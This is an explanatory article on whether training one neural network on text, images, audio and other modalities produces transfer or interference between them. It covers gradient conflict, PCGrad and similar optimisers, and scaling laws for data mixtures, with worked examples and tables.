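# Does training on many modalities produce shared general competence or interference?

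## What joint training is and how transfer between modalities is measured

A modality is a kind of data with its own format, such as text, images, video, audio or the actions of a robot. Joint training, also called multimodal training, trains one neural network on several modalities, so that the same parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, also called weights) process all of them. One motive is the limited supply of text. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Modeling* that good text is running out while images and video remain plentiful. Whether visual data can make up for the missing text depends on how training on it affects the network's other abilities. If training on images also improves language ability, developers should mix the two freely, but if it damages language ability, separate models may be better.

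### One network for several kinds of data

Most current multimodal models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Images and sound must first be converted into vectors or tokens. Tong and colleagues use an image encoder, a separate, previously trained network, to turn each 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors. They then place these 256 vectors in the sequence between two marker tokens. The other common method converts everything into entries from a fixed list. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, converted each image into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192, and speech into 50 codes per second from a list of 2,000. With both methods, the transformer receives a sequence of vectors.

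The vectors pass through a stack of blocks with the same structure. The standard 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) has 16. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer combines information from different tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, and adds up their values in proportion to the match. This lets the word "dog" in a caption draw on the image patches that show the dog. A text token can draw only on what came before it, because the model generates text from left to right, but the patches of one image can draw on each other in both directions. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, multiplying its vector by large matrices with a simple non-linear function in between.

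In the simplest design, text and image tokens pass through the same weights. Other designs give each modality some weights of its own. By default, Tong and colleagues share the attention layers but give each modality its own feed-forward layers. This brings the model to 2.3 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1.5 billion.

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward layer with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and adds a router, a small component that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Training determines which experts handle pictures, so the designer does not have to decide in advance. One of Tong and colleagues' models has 256 experts in each such layer and uses 16 per token, so only 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion parameters are active for each token. The total number of parameters can therefore grow while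 the computation per token stays the same.

### Loss and gradients

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Papers usually report this as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 15 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

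Models that treat images as codes can use the same loss for them. Where images remain continuous vectors, the usual task is denoising. Tong and colleagues take the clean image vectors *z*, draw random noise *ε* and a number *t* between 0 and 1, and mix them:

*z*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *t* *z*

The model sees the mixture and must predict *z* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the image. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions, in this case for 25 steps. The training objective is then a weighted sum:

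*L* = 1.0 × *L*(text) + 3.0 × *L*(image)

The gradient of this loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The optimiser moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this over many batches. Since the loss is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same weighted sum of the text gradient and the image gradient. A step that lowers the image loss therefore also changes the parameters used for text, which can lower or raise the text loss. Gradient conflict occurs when the two gradients have a negative inner product.

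The choice of 1.0 and 3.0 as loss weights affects the results. When Tong and colleagues had the weights adjust automatically during training on the same data, their model's score for matching pictures to detailed prompts rose from 0.570 to 0.612, but its text perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36. Some of what looks like harm from images may therefore come from how heavily the image loss is weighted.

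### Transfer and interference

Transfer is the change in performance on one task or modality caused by also training on another. For modalities A and B it is a difference between two models:

transfer from A to B = loss on B without A − loss on B with A

A positive result means that training on modality A helped with modality B, and the two then share some competence. Interference is negative transfer during joint training, whatever its cause. Transfer can differ by direction, so text may help with images while images do nothing for text. Zero transfer means that the network has learned a second modality without getting worse at the first. This is efficient, but it isn't evidence that anything learned in one modality helped with the other.

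Joint training is older than the transformer. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks in which all tasks shared a single layer of intermediate units. In one experiment, the network received a strip of a simulated road image and predicted the steering direction. When Caruana added eight more outputs, including the position of the road's edges and centre, the steering error was about 16 percent lower than that of the best single-task network. The benefit disappeared when he shuffled the extra labels at random among the examples, so it had come from the information in the labels and not from having more outputs. The effect was not always positive. A network that predicted a robot's sensor readings at several distances did 11 percent better at eight metres when it learned all distances together, but 3 percent worse at one metre, a difference that was not statistically significant.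 By 2022 researchers were applying the same principle to large generative models. Aghajanyan and colleagues cite several from that year, including CM3, which combined text and images from the web, and *A Generalist Agent*, which added games and robot control.

In Caruana's early experiments, the extra tasks were extra labels on the same road images, so adding them did not reduce the data available for learning to steer. In a large model, every image token takes computation that could have gone to a text token, and the experimenter has to decide whether to count that lost text training as part of the effect of adding images.

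### The choice of baseline

Consider an invented example. A laboratory trains three models of the same size and tests them on the same unseen text.

| Model (invented) | Text tokens | Image tokens | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50 billion | none | 15.0 |
| Images added | 50 billion | 50 billion | 14.9 |
| Half and half | 25 billion | 25 billion | 16.1 |

Compared with the text-only model, adding images appears to help slightly, and the half-and-half mixture appears clearly harmful. Only the first comparison tests transfer, because it holds the amount of text constant. The half-and-half result also includes the effect of removing 25 billion text tokens. Separating the two effects would require a fourth model trained on 25 billion text tokens and nothing else. If its perplexity were 16.4, images would have helped in the half-and-half mixture too, and the missing text would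 account for all of the damage. The comparison at equal text is the one that tests whether knowledge moves between modalities, though a developer with a fixed budget may care more about the comparison at equal total tokens.

Tong and colleagues ran this experiment on a grid with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of text and the same range for images. At a fixed amount of text, adding images slightly improved perplexity on unseen web text and slightly worsened it on a private collection of notes. So even with the right baseline, whether the measured transfer is positive or negative can depend on which text the experimenter tests.

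In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report experiments that support both answers, depending on how computation is counted. They trained models on 250 billion text tokens plus up to 75 billion tokens of image data with accompanying text. They then used a scaling law (a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and data) to estimate how much computation each mixture needs to match the text loss of a text-only model. The mixtures need roughly 5 to 10 percent less computation if only text tokens are counted, but 5 to 17 percent more if all tokens are. These estimates assume a well-chosen model size for each computation budget, so the results may not hold for a model of fixed size.

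Other baselines have their own complications. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), the multimodal models learn from 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions, which keeps the language budget at 100 million words. Because the kind of text also changes, a worse language score could come from the style of the captions rather than from the pictures. Aghajanyan and colleagues compare a joint model with two separate models that receive the same number of tokens per modality. They call the result competition if the joint model does worse and synergy if it does better. Each separate model is as large as the joint one, so the pair has twice the parameters. The comparison also averages the two losses, so a gain in speech can hide a loss in text.

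Adding data also lengthens training, and the extra computation might itself affect the results. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests this with a model that processes both modalities in full but has the loss weight of one set to zero. Its results closely matched those of the ordinary single-modality baseline. In *JUICE*, however, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of training did matter. Their model generates both captions and images by denoising. When they added examples in which caption and image were both noisy, the caption score rose from 79.4 to 88.8. The score on GenEval, which tests whether generated pictures contain the requested objects in the requested arrangement, rose from 36.3 to 48.4. These examples also gave the network more targets to learn from. A comparison model that trained until it had seen as many targets caught up on captions (89.3) but reached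 only 43.2 on GenEval. More training can therefore account for the caption gain and over half of the image gain. Part of the remainder seems to come from exchange between the modalities, since blocking attention between them on the added examples lowered the score by about three points. Li and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences should be treated with caution.

### Loss and benchmark scores

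Loss and benchmark scores can rank the same two models differently. Loss responds to small changes, so it suits small-scale experiments, but losses can be compared only on the same test data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* therefore varies the images and measures the loss on unchanged text, or does the reverse. Image losses from different encoders cannot be compared at all because they differ greatly in magnitude.

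Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what users want, but they are less sensitive. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the average over 16 text benchmarks stayed about level whatever the share of image data, although the fitted loss curves differed. Scores on spatial puzzles posed purely in text also improved, which the average did not show.

Scores depend on test settings too. Image generators have a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At one common setting, Li and colleagues' joint model scored 48.4 on GenEval and a model trained only to generate images scored 47.9. With the best setting for each, the image-only model scored 51.2 and the joint model still scored 48.4, so joint training lowered the score by almost three points in this comparison but not in the first.

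Visual question answering (answering questions about an image) is the usual test of visual understanding, but it makes transfer harder to measure. Before the test, Tong and colleagues train each model further on about seven million instruction examples. A text-only model has never received input from an image encoder, so it needs an additional stage to connect the two. Its final score reflects both its original training and how well it adapted afterwards.

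### Training from scratch and adapting a language model

Developers build many multimodal systems by attaching an image encoder to an already trained language model, an approach known as late fusion. This takes little compute, but it makes transfer hard to measure. The language model may already have learned from text much of what it appears to learn from images. If its text scores fall, the cause could be the images or simply resuming training on different data. Tong and colleagues say they trained from random weights to avoid this inherited knowledge.

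Studies that train "from scratch" differ in how much pretraining they build on. Tong and colleagues train their main network from scratch, but their default image encoder, SigLIP 2, is already fully trained. Its training included captions, so the system has some information about how pictures relate to words before joint training begins. Wu and colleagues avoid this by feeding image patches to the transformer through a single projection layer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* starts from random weights to test what language does for vision, but its experiments on how image understanding and image generation affect each other start from a language model trained on 50 billion tokens. The results of those later experiments therefore apply to a network that already has basic language ability.

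## How the gradients of different tasks help or oppose each other

In joint training, the gradients show whether a small step on one task helps or harms another. Call the tasks *u*, such as answering questions about images, and *g*, such as generating images. Their losses are L_u and L_g, and g_u and g_g are the gradients of these losses with respect to the shared parameters θ. Suppose the optimiser takes one step on task *g* alone, from θ to θ − η g_g, where η is the step size. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss near θ as a straight slope, gives the effect on the other task:

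L_u(θ − η g_g) − L_u(θ) ≈ −η ⟨g_u, g_g⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. A step on image generation also lowers the understanding loss if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative, in which case the gradients conflict. The error in the approximation grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature of the loss, so the rule holds only for small steps. Researchers usually report the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths and runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

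The inner product of two tasks' gradients is symmetric, so to first order, a gradient step on generation changes the understanding loss by as much as a step on understanding with the same learning rate changes the generation loss. Transfer over a whole training run can differ between the two directions, so it must depend on more than this inner product.

### A worked example

If a network has two shared parameters and the gradients of tasks *u* and *g* are g_u = (1, 0) and g_g = (−0.5, 1), their inner product is −0.5 and their cosine is about −0.45. The tasks conflict, and a step on *g* alone would raise L_u by 0.5η. Joint training instead uses the sum of the gradients, (0.5, 1). The inner product of this sum with g_u is 0.5 and with g_g is 0.75, so both losses fall, though L_u falls half as fast as it would if the network trained on *u* alone.

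Multiplying the loss of *g* by three triples g_g to (−1.5, 3). Tong and colleagues give the image loss three times the weight of the text loss. The cosine is still −0.45, but the gradients now sum to (−0.5, 3), and a gradient descent step using that sum raises L_u by 0.5η.

| Update | Direction | Change in L_u | Change in L_g (with its weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original g_g | (0.5, 1) | −0.5η | −0.75η |
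| Sum, g_g tripled | (−0.5, 3) | +0.5η | −9.75η |
| Gradient surgery, g_g tripled | (0.8, 3.4) | −0.8η | −9η |

The relative size of the gradients therefore matters as well as their direction. A step on the sum raises L_u only if the cosine is negative and g_g is more than −1/cosine times as long as g_u. In the example, this limit is about 2.2. The original g_g is 1.1 times as long as g_u, which is below the limit, and the tripled g_g is 3.4 times as long, which is above it. At a cosine of −0.1, g_g would have to be more than 10 times as long as g_u.

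### Gradient surgery and related optimisers

The last row of the table shows a correction that Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. Their method, PCGrad (short for projecting conflicting gradients), leaves the gradients alone when their inner product is zero or positive. When it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the component that points against the other:

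g_u′ = g_u − (⟨g_u, g_g⟩ / ‖g_g‖²) g_g

With the tripled gradient, the inner product is −1.5 and the squared length of g_g is 11.25, so g_u′ = (1, 0) + 0.133 × (−1.5, 3) = (0.8, 0.4). Projecting g_g in the same way gives (0, 3). A step along the sum of the two projected gradients lowers both losses, and task *g* loses less than a tenth of its progress. With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the projection for every conflicting pair in random order.

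Yu and colleagues did not consider conflict harmful in itself, because the sum of the gradients is still the correct direction for lowering the total loss. They expected damage when three conditions coincide: the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss curves sharply upwards along the step. The first-order rule then overestimates the gain on the dominant task and underestimates the damage to the other. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad's projections reduce both to zero and training stalls, even where the plain sum would still make progress. Yu and colleagues proved that on convex losses with small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the optimum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They thought an exact stall unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches of data are noisy. In their experiments, PCGrad improved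 multi-task reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns several tasks from rewards, by more than 30 percentage points.

Other optimisers use the same per-task gradients differently. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the tripled example it gives a weight of about 0.84 to g_u and 0.16 to g_g, and the step lowers both losses by 0.59η. IMTL uses a direction that forms the same angle with every gradient. GradDrop works on one parameter at a time and, where the gradients differ in sign, randomly discards either the positive or the negative entries. All these methods need a separate gradient for each task, which takes extra memory and time.

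### Do these optimisers beat a weighted sum?

In 2022 two groups tested whether this extra computation was worthwhile. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese (*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, 2022). As a baseline, they varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent, which amounts to varying the weights in an ordinary weighted sum of losses. These models traced a Pareto front, a curve on which no model can improve at one language without getting worse at the other. The models trained with PCGrad, MGDA and the other optimisers fell on this curve, never beyond it. In most runs the task weights these optimisers assigned hardly changed during training, so the optimisers behaved much like a fixed weighted sum.

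Xin and colleagues argue that the earlier gains often came from poorly tuned baselines. They simulated the common practice of trying only three widely spaced learning rates. Which three they chose changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did, enough to make an ordinary method look inferior. The extra computation was also better used on a deeper model. Calculating separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained on the plain sum of the losses, ran at about that slower speed and did better on both languages.

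Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, using an even simpler baseline, the unweighted sum of the losses. Once they added standard regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) and stabilisation, no specialised optimiser consistently beat this baseline in image classification or in reinforcement learning, where PCGrad's largest reported gain had been. They suggest that the specialised optimisers succeeded in earlier work because they act as regularisers.

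One of Xin and colleagues' experiments casts doubt on the idea that specialised optimisers help by regularising. They paired French, which had 41 million training examples, with Romanian, which had only 600,000. Overfitting was a real danger, so regularisation should have helped most here. But a weighted sum of the two losses, with weights near 0.3 and 0.7, gave the best test results on both languages at once. The specialised optimisers settled on nearly equal weights and did considerably worse.

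Later work has supported the weighted sum but found that the choice of weights matters. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) compared joint models with single-dataset models of the same size. The best weights were rarely equal, though weights that worked in a small model usually worked in a larger one too. Larger models also benefited more from joint training. For example, joint training on photographs and sketches went from harmful to helpful as the model grew. Yet the amount of gradient conflict hardly changed with model size or weights, even as interference disappeared, which suggests that conflict is not the main cause of interference.

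### Conflict measured in unified models

Those experiments used tasks within a single modality. Text and images differ from each other more than those tasks do, and so do the objectives of a unified model, which is one network trained both to understand and to generate more than one modality. Several groups have measured gradient conflict in such models.

Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-X*, compared the gradients from text-only data and image–text pairs in a transformer that shares all its layers. They averaged each gradient over more than 60 batches and two million tokens to reduce noise. Because even two samples of the same data give different gradients, they also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients from two random halves of the mixed data. They define conflict as how far the text–image cosine falls below this baseline, so gradients can conflict by this measure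 without pointing in opposing directions. Conflict was strongest in the layers nearest the input and output and weaker in the middle, both in the feed-forward layers and in two parts of the attention layers. Hao and colleagues attribute this to low-level differences between the modalities, since image codes are much harder to predict from the preceding codes than words are in English, German or Chinese. They then gave each modality its own layers near the input and output.

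The same measure is also positive between different kinds of text. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model from Alibaba, the conflict was 0.13 between code and mathematics, 0.29 between mathematics and Wikipedia text, and 0.38 between code and Wikipedia text. Code and mathematics conflicted least in all five language models that Hao and colleagues tested. Developers routinely train one model on all three, so some conflict does not by itself mean that two kinds of data should be kept apart. These values are not directly comparable with those for text and images, which come from an early stage of a different model.

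Hao and colleagues also offer evidence that low conflict goes with transfer. A version of Qwen2.5-3B specialised for code scored higher than the original model on mathematics problems (26.1 against 6.0) but lower on a test of general knowledge (60.8 against 65.0). This fits the pattern, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the code model's training data may have included mathematics.

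Zhang and Tang (2025) tested the first-order rule in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, using DeepSeek's unified model Janus-Pro. During joint training, the gradients of image understanding and image generation had an average cosine of −0.13. Zhang and Tang then took steps on generation alone and compared the change in the understanding loss with the change the rule predicts. The correlation was 0.84, so the rule accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in these one-step effects.

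They also traced the conflict to individual tokens. Each task's gradient is a sum of contributions from its tokens, so the inner product of the two gradients is the sum of the inner products for all pairs of tokens, one from each task. About 68 percent of the pairs had negative inner products, which added up to −2.68. The other 32 percent were positive and added up to 1.42, which gives the overall −1.27. The tasks therefore agree on many pairs of tokens, which a single cosine doesn't show.

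Joint training also lowered scores on all five benchmarks where Zhang and Tang compared it with single-task training. The score on MMMU, a test of expert-level questions about images, fell from 38.5 to 36.3, and the GenEval score for image generation fell from 0.74 to 0.73. When the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is −0.13, a step along their sum harms understanding only if the generation gradient is more than 7.5 times as long as the understanding gradient. The average cosine alone therefore cannot explain the drop in understanding.

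Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Layers* that the conflict between understanding and generation also depends on position within the image. Models such as Janus-Pro and the smaller Show-o generate an image as a sequence of codes, starting at the top left. The team divided this sequence into 16 equal stretches and measured, for each layer, the cosine between the understanding gradient and each stretch's share of the generation gradient. In Show-o, the average cosine was −0.18 for the first quarter of the image and −0.02 for the last. The most negative cosine for any single layer and stretch was −0.42 in Show-o and −0.37 in Janus-Pro.

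Early codes set the image's layout, and later ones fill in texture. In line with this, conflict was stronger at positions from which a simple linear model could recover more of the image's overall content. Early codes also produce larger gradients, but most of the pattern remained after the researchers scaled the gradients to equal length. The pattern was weaker in Janus-Pro, which has a separate image encoder for understanding and so does not use the generation codes for that task.

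The team then removed the part of the generation gradient that opposed understanding, but only in the six stretches with the most conflict. They trained small adapter matrices added to Show-o and ran each method with three random seeds.

| Training of Show-o | MME (image understanding) | GenEval (image generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 1339 | 0.550 |
| Correction at six random stretches | 1364 | 0.574 |
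| Correction at the six most conflicting stretches | 1418 | 0.627 |
| Single-task models | 1431 | 0.641 |

The correction recovered most of the loss from joint training on both tasks, though it made fine texture in the generated images slightly worse. Applied at random positions, it recovered about a third as much, so the choice of positions mattered. These results are the best evidence so far that removing conflict can improve a unified model. However, all the runs used equal shares of understanding and generation data, so they do not rule out Xin and colleagues' objection that better task weights might have achieved the same result.

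### Does conflict predict the final result?

The same four researchers published a much less favourable result in September 2026. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that many new unified models are designed to reduce gradient conflict, but nobody had checked whether models with less conflict end up better. Checking this requires dozens of complete training runs, so they built a model small enough to train on a laptop.

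Its world is a grid of 5 by 5 cells in eight colours, containing six to eight rectangular objects. For generation, the network reads a description of the objects and produces the colour of every cell. For understanding, it reads the grid and answers a question about it, such as what colour a cell is or how many cells have a given colour. Both tasks share all 3.2 million parameters. Combining seven ways of merging the gradients, including the plain sum, PCGrad and MGDA, with three data mixtures and three random seeds gave 63 base configurations. Another 12 runs tested an intervention and 18 used a larger network of 6.7 million parameters, for a total of 93.

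The researchers measured conflict about a quarter of the way through training and compared it with the final score, the average of the accuracies on the two tasks. None of the measures based on gradient direction predicted the score reliably. The strongest rank correlation was −0.20 (95 percent confidence interval −0.46 to 0.08). When they measured conflict at the end of training instead, some correlations were larger, but configurations with more conflict unexpectedly tended to score better. PCGrad and CAGrad, a related method, had the most layers with negative cosines and also the highest average scores, though their lead over the plain sum was tiny. MGDA had the fewest such layers, but its understanding accuracy was 0.39, against 0.63 for the plain sum. With one method, the model failed to learn generation at all, even though the conflict measurements looked normal.

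Jiang and colleagues removed a growing fraction of the generation gradient's component along the understanding gradient. Removing the whole component lowered the final score by 0.002, much less than the spread of 0.037 between random seeds. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the average conflict was only 0.005 before the intervention, which left almost nothing to remove. The intervention also removed the component when it was helpful, whereas the correction in *Beyond Layers* removed only the harmful part.

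Other measures tracked performance better. The final training loss had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the final score, compared with −0.42 for the loss a quarter of the way through training. Across all checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.70 with the effective rank of the network's internal features (roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary) and 0.53 with how accurately a linear classifier could read the answer from those features. Among the runs that mastered generation, the best measure was how often the model correctly answered questions about its own generated grids, with a correlation of 0.85. The internal measurements come from the same checkpoints as the scores, so they reflect a model's current performance rather than predict its later performance.

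Such a small testbed can show that gradient conflict does not always lead to a worse final model, and that reducing conflict is not in itself an improvement. It cannot show that conflict is harmless in Janus-Pro or Show-o, where the measured cosines were far more negative. Of the 63 configurations, 47 mastered generation, so their scores differed mainly in understanding, which left little trade-off between the tasks to explain. With 63 configurations, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more, so a weaker relationship may exist.

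### Local conflict and the end of training

The audit and the token-level measurements are compatible, because the first-order rule describes one step and training takes many thousands. If a generation step raises the understanding loss, the understanding gradient usually grows, and later steps can bring the loss back down. Most large models also train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, so the actual step differs from the plain gradient step in the rule.

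Gradients also tend to conflict more as joint training succeeds. At the minimum of the summed loss, the total gradient is zero, so g_u = −g_g and the cosine is −1, unless both gradients are zero. Consider a single parameter θ with losses L_u = (θ − a)² and L_g = (θ + a)². Their sum is lowest at θ = 0, where the gradients are −2a and 2a and each loss equals a². Sharing the parameter therefore raises each task's loss from 0 to 1 if a is 1, but only to 0.0001 if a is 0.01. The cosine is −1 in both cases, so it does not distinguish a large compromise from a negligible one. In a real network, noise from small batches also pushes measured cosines towards zero.

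The rule concerns the loss on training data, whereas transfer depends on performance on new data. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) separated the two by comparing joint and single-task models at equal training loss. In one experiment they split a set of clothing pictures into halves and treated each half as a task. Adding the second half to training improved test accuracy on the first half, but adding it with shuffled labels reduced that accuracy. Both effects appeared early, when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. Five sets of tasks, covering images and text, showed similar early gaps. Failure to finish optimising the training loss therefore does not fully explain the negative transfer in these experiments.

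Mueller and colleagues then varied the amount of conflict by training three image-classification tasks alongside different sets of other tasks. More conflict was associated with less favourable optimisation, including solutions at which small changes to the parameters raised the loss more sharply. But conflict had almost no relation to test accuracy, and in fish recognition the companion tasks with the most conflict gave the best accuracy. None of these experiments combined modalities in one network, so the result may not carry over fully to text and images. If transfer appears as early with text and images, a short trial run tested on unseen data would be a better way to decide whether to train two modalities together than measuring the angle between their gradients.

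## How modalities compete for parameters and data

A short trial run shows whether two modalities help each other at one model size and with one amount of data, but developers usually want to know what will happen in a much larger run. Scaling laws fitted to many small runs can provide an estimate. They also distinguish two ways an added modality can hurt performance. In capacity competition, the modalities share a limited number of parameters. Training on one modality may also make each token of another less useful. A larger model should reduce the first problem, and more data should reduce the second.

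### The ordinary scaling law

For a single kind of data, most researchers use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the data grow.

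Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted this formula separately to seven modalities: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They treated two datasets as different modalities if a model trained on one had more than three times its usual perplexity on the other, which is why code counts separately from text. The exponents differed widely. For model size, α was 0.37 for code, 0.31 for speech, 0.18 for text and 0.13 for images. Making the model ten times larger cuts the size term by 57 percent for code, but only 26 percent for images.

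### The competition barrier

Aghajanyan and colleagues then extended the formula to pairs of modalities. Their project comprised more than 250 experiments, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters and 5 to 100 billion training tokens. They chose seven pairs, such as speech with text and molecules with code, and gave each modality half of the tokens. The loss of the joint model, averaged over modalities *i* and *j*, is:

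L(N, D_i, D_j) = ½ [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] − C + A′ / N^α′ + B′ / (D_i + D_j)^β′

The bracket contains the losses of two separate models, each trained on one modality. C is the largest possible benefit of joint training, which comes from information the two modalities share. The last two terms represent competition, one for parameters and one for data. Each pair of modalities has its own values for C and the primed constants.

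C stays the same at every scale, while the competition terms shrink. A small joint model can therefore be worse than two separate models and a large one better. The changeover comes where the two sides balance, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call the competition barrier:

C = A′ / N^α′ + B′ / (D_i + D_j)^β′

Many combinations of model size and data satisfy this equation. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the researchers looked for the combination that minimized this number. For speech and text, it was 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. This was an extrapolation, since they had fitted the law to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. To test it, they trained models with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of speech, of text, or of both. The joint model crossed the barrier, as predicted.

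The experiment supports the predicted location of the barrier for speech and text, but a result for one pair of modalities can't show that every pair has a barrier. The formula makes a crossing hard to avoid because, if C is positive, the competition terms must eventually fall below it, however strong they are at first.

Competition was also visible during training. In one speech-and-text run with 2.7 billion parameters, speech perplexity stopped improving for about 15,000 steps, although the average over both modalities kept falling smoothly. Such pauses were rarer in larger models. Modality pairs with a low α′, whose competition for parameters fades slowly, had more of these pauses and more sudden jumps in gradient size, a sign of unstable training.

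### A separate law for each modality

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed law so far. It reports 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models trained on text, images and audio. The models had 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters and trained on up to 150 billion tokens. In each layer, a token passed through 2 of 16 experts, plus one expert that all tokens used. Images and audio were represented as discrete codes.

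Their law gives every modality its own loss, so it can show which one suffers from sharing. It keeps the ordinary form but replaces parameters and data with effective amounts:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Effective parameters measure how much of the model remains available to the target modality, meaning the one whose loss the formula predicts:

N_eff = N × exp(c × (1 − h))

Here *h* is the target's share of all training tokens, so 1 − *h* is the share of everything else. If the coefficient *c* is negative, other data reduce the capacity available to the target. When a model is trained on the target alone, *h* = 1 and all its parameters are available to the target.

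Effective data start from the number of unique tokens of the target modality, which the law multiplies by two factors:

D_eff = D_unique × φ(r) × exp(Σ v_k h_k)

The first factor, φ(r), is the value of going through the same data *r* times. The second represents transfer. For every other modality *k*, it multiplies that modality's share *h_k* by a transfer coefficient *v_k*, which is positive if *k* helps the target and negative if it interferes. The exponential function keeps the amount of data from becoming negative, which could happen for a scarce modality in a large mixture if transfer were modeled by the more natural method of adding or subtracting tokens.

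Unlike Aghajanyan and colleagues' law, this one has no constant benefit C. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that a model with unlimited text and unlimited parameters would gain nothing from images, so images cannot lower the minimum text loss. They accept that a constant would make sense for the joint loss on paired modalities. Under their law, interference shrinks with scale but never becomes a benefit.

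In the fit to all runs, the transfer coefficient was −0.558 from vision to text and −0.583 from text to vision, although text-to-vision transfer was positive for image understanding alone. Vision interfered most strongly with audio (−0.795), while text interfered with audio mildly (−0.102). The coefficients from audio to text and vision were slightly positive but varied too much between fits to be distinguished from zero.

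Repetition matters because many developers have far less audio and image data than text. The law gives the value of *r* passes as:

φ(r) = 1 + R × (1 − exp(−(r − 1) / R))

The first pass over a dataset counts as 1, each further pass adds less, and the total can never exceed 1 + *R*. The fitted *R* is 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio. For image data, the second pass is worth 63 percent of a pass over fresh data, the third 23 percent and the fifth 3 percent. For audio, the third pass is still worth 43 percent and the fifth 14 percent. Earlier work on text found that up to four passes did little harm. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their results may differ partly because of their architecture, since mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated text more than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

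They recommend stopping after about two passes, but their example shows that this is not a fixed rule. They used the law to plan a model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of 15 trillion tokens, with all three modalities equally important. The best plan had 9.7 trillion text tokens, 2.6 passes over 1 trillion image tokens and 5.3 passes over 500 billion audio tokens. According to φ, those 5.3 passes are worth only as much as 2.6 passes over fresh data. But the extra passes also increase audio's share of the mixture, which increases the effective parameters for audio. The planned model is 14 times larger than any used to fit the law, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

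### Two worked examples

In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens, each seen once, vision makes up 1/11 of the total, or 0.091. The transfer factor for text is exp(−0.558 × 0.091) = 0.95, so the images reduce the effective amount of text data by about 5 percent. With a text exponent β of 0.337, this multiplies the data term by 0.95^−0.337, an increase of about 1.7 percent. Effective parameters for text also fall by about 4 percent, which raises the size term by 1.4 percent. These two terms are only part of the loss, so the loss itself rises by less than 2 percent.

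The same mixture hurts vision far more, even though the coefficient is almost the same, because text makes up 0.909 of the tokens. Since exp(−0.583 × 0.909) is 0.59, the 100 billion vision tokens are equivalent to only 59 billion, and the data term of the vision loss rises by about 31 percent.

The second example concerns parameters. Suppose the target modality supplies 10 percent of the training tokens and other modalities the remaining 90 percent.

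| Target modality | Coefficient *c* | Effective parameters | Rise in the size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.457 | 0.66 of the total | 15% |
| Vision | −0.846 | 0.47 of the total | 54% |
| Audio | −1.873 | 0.19 of the total | 73% |

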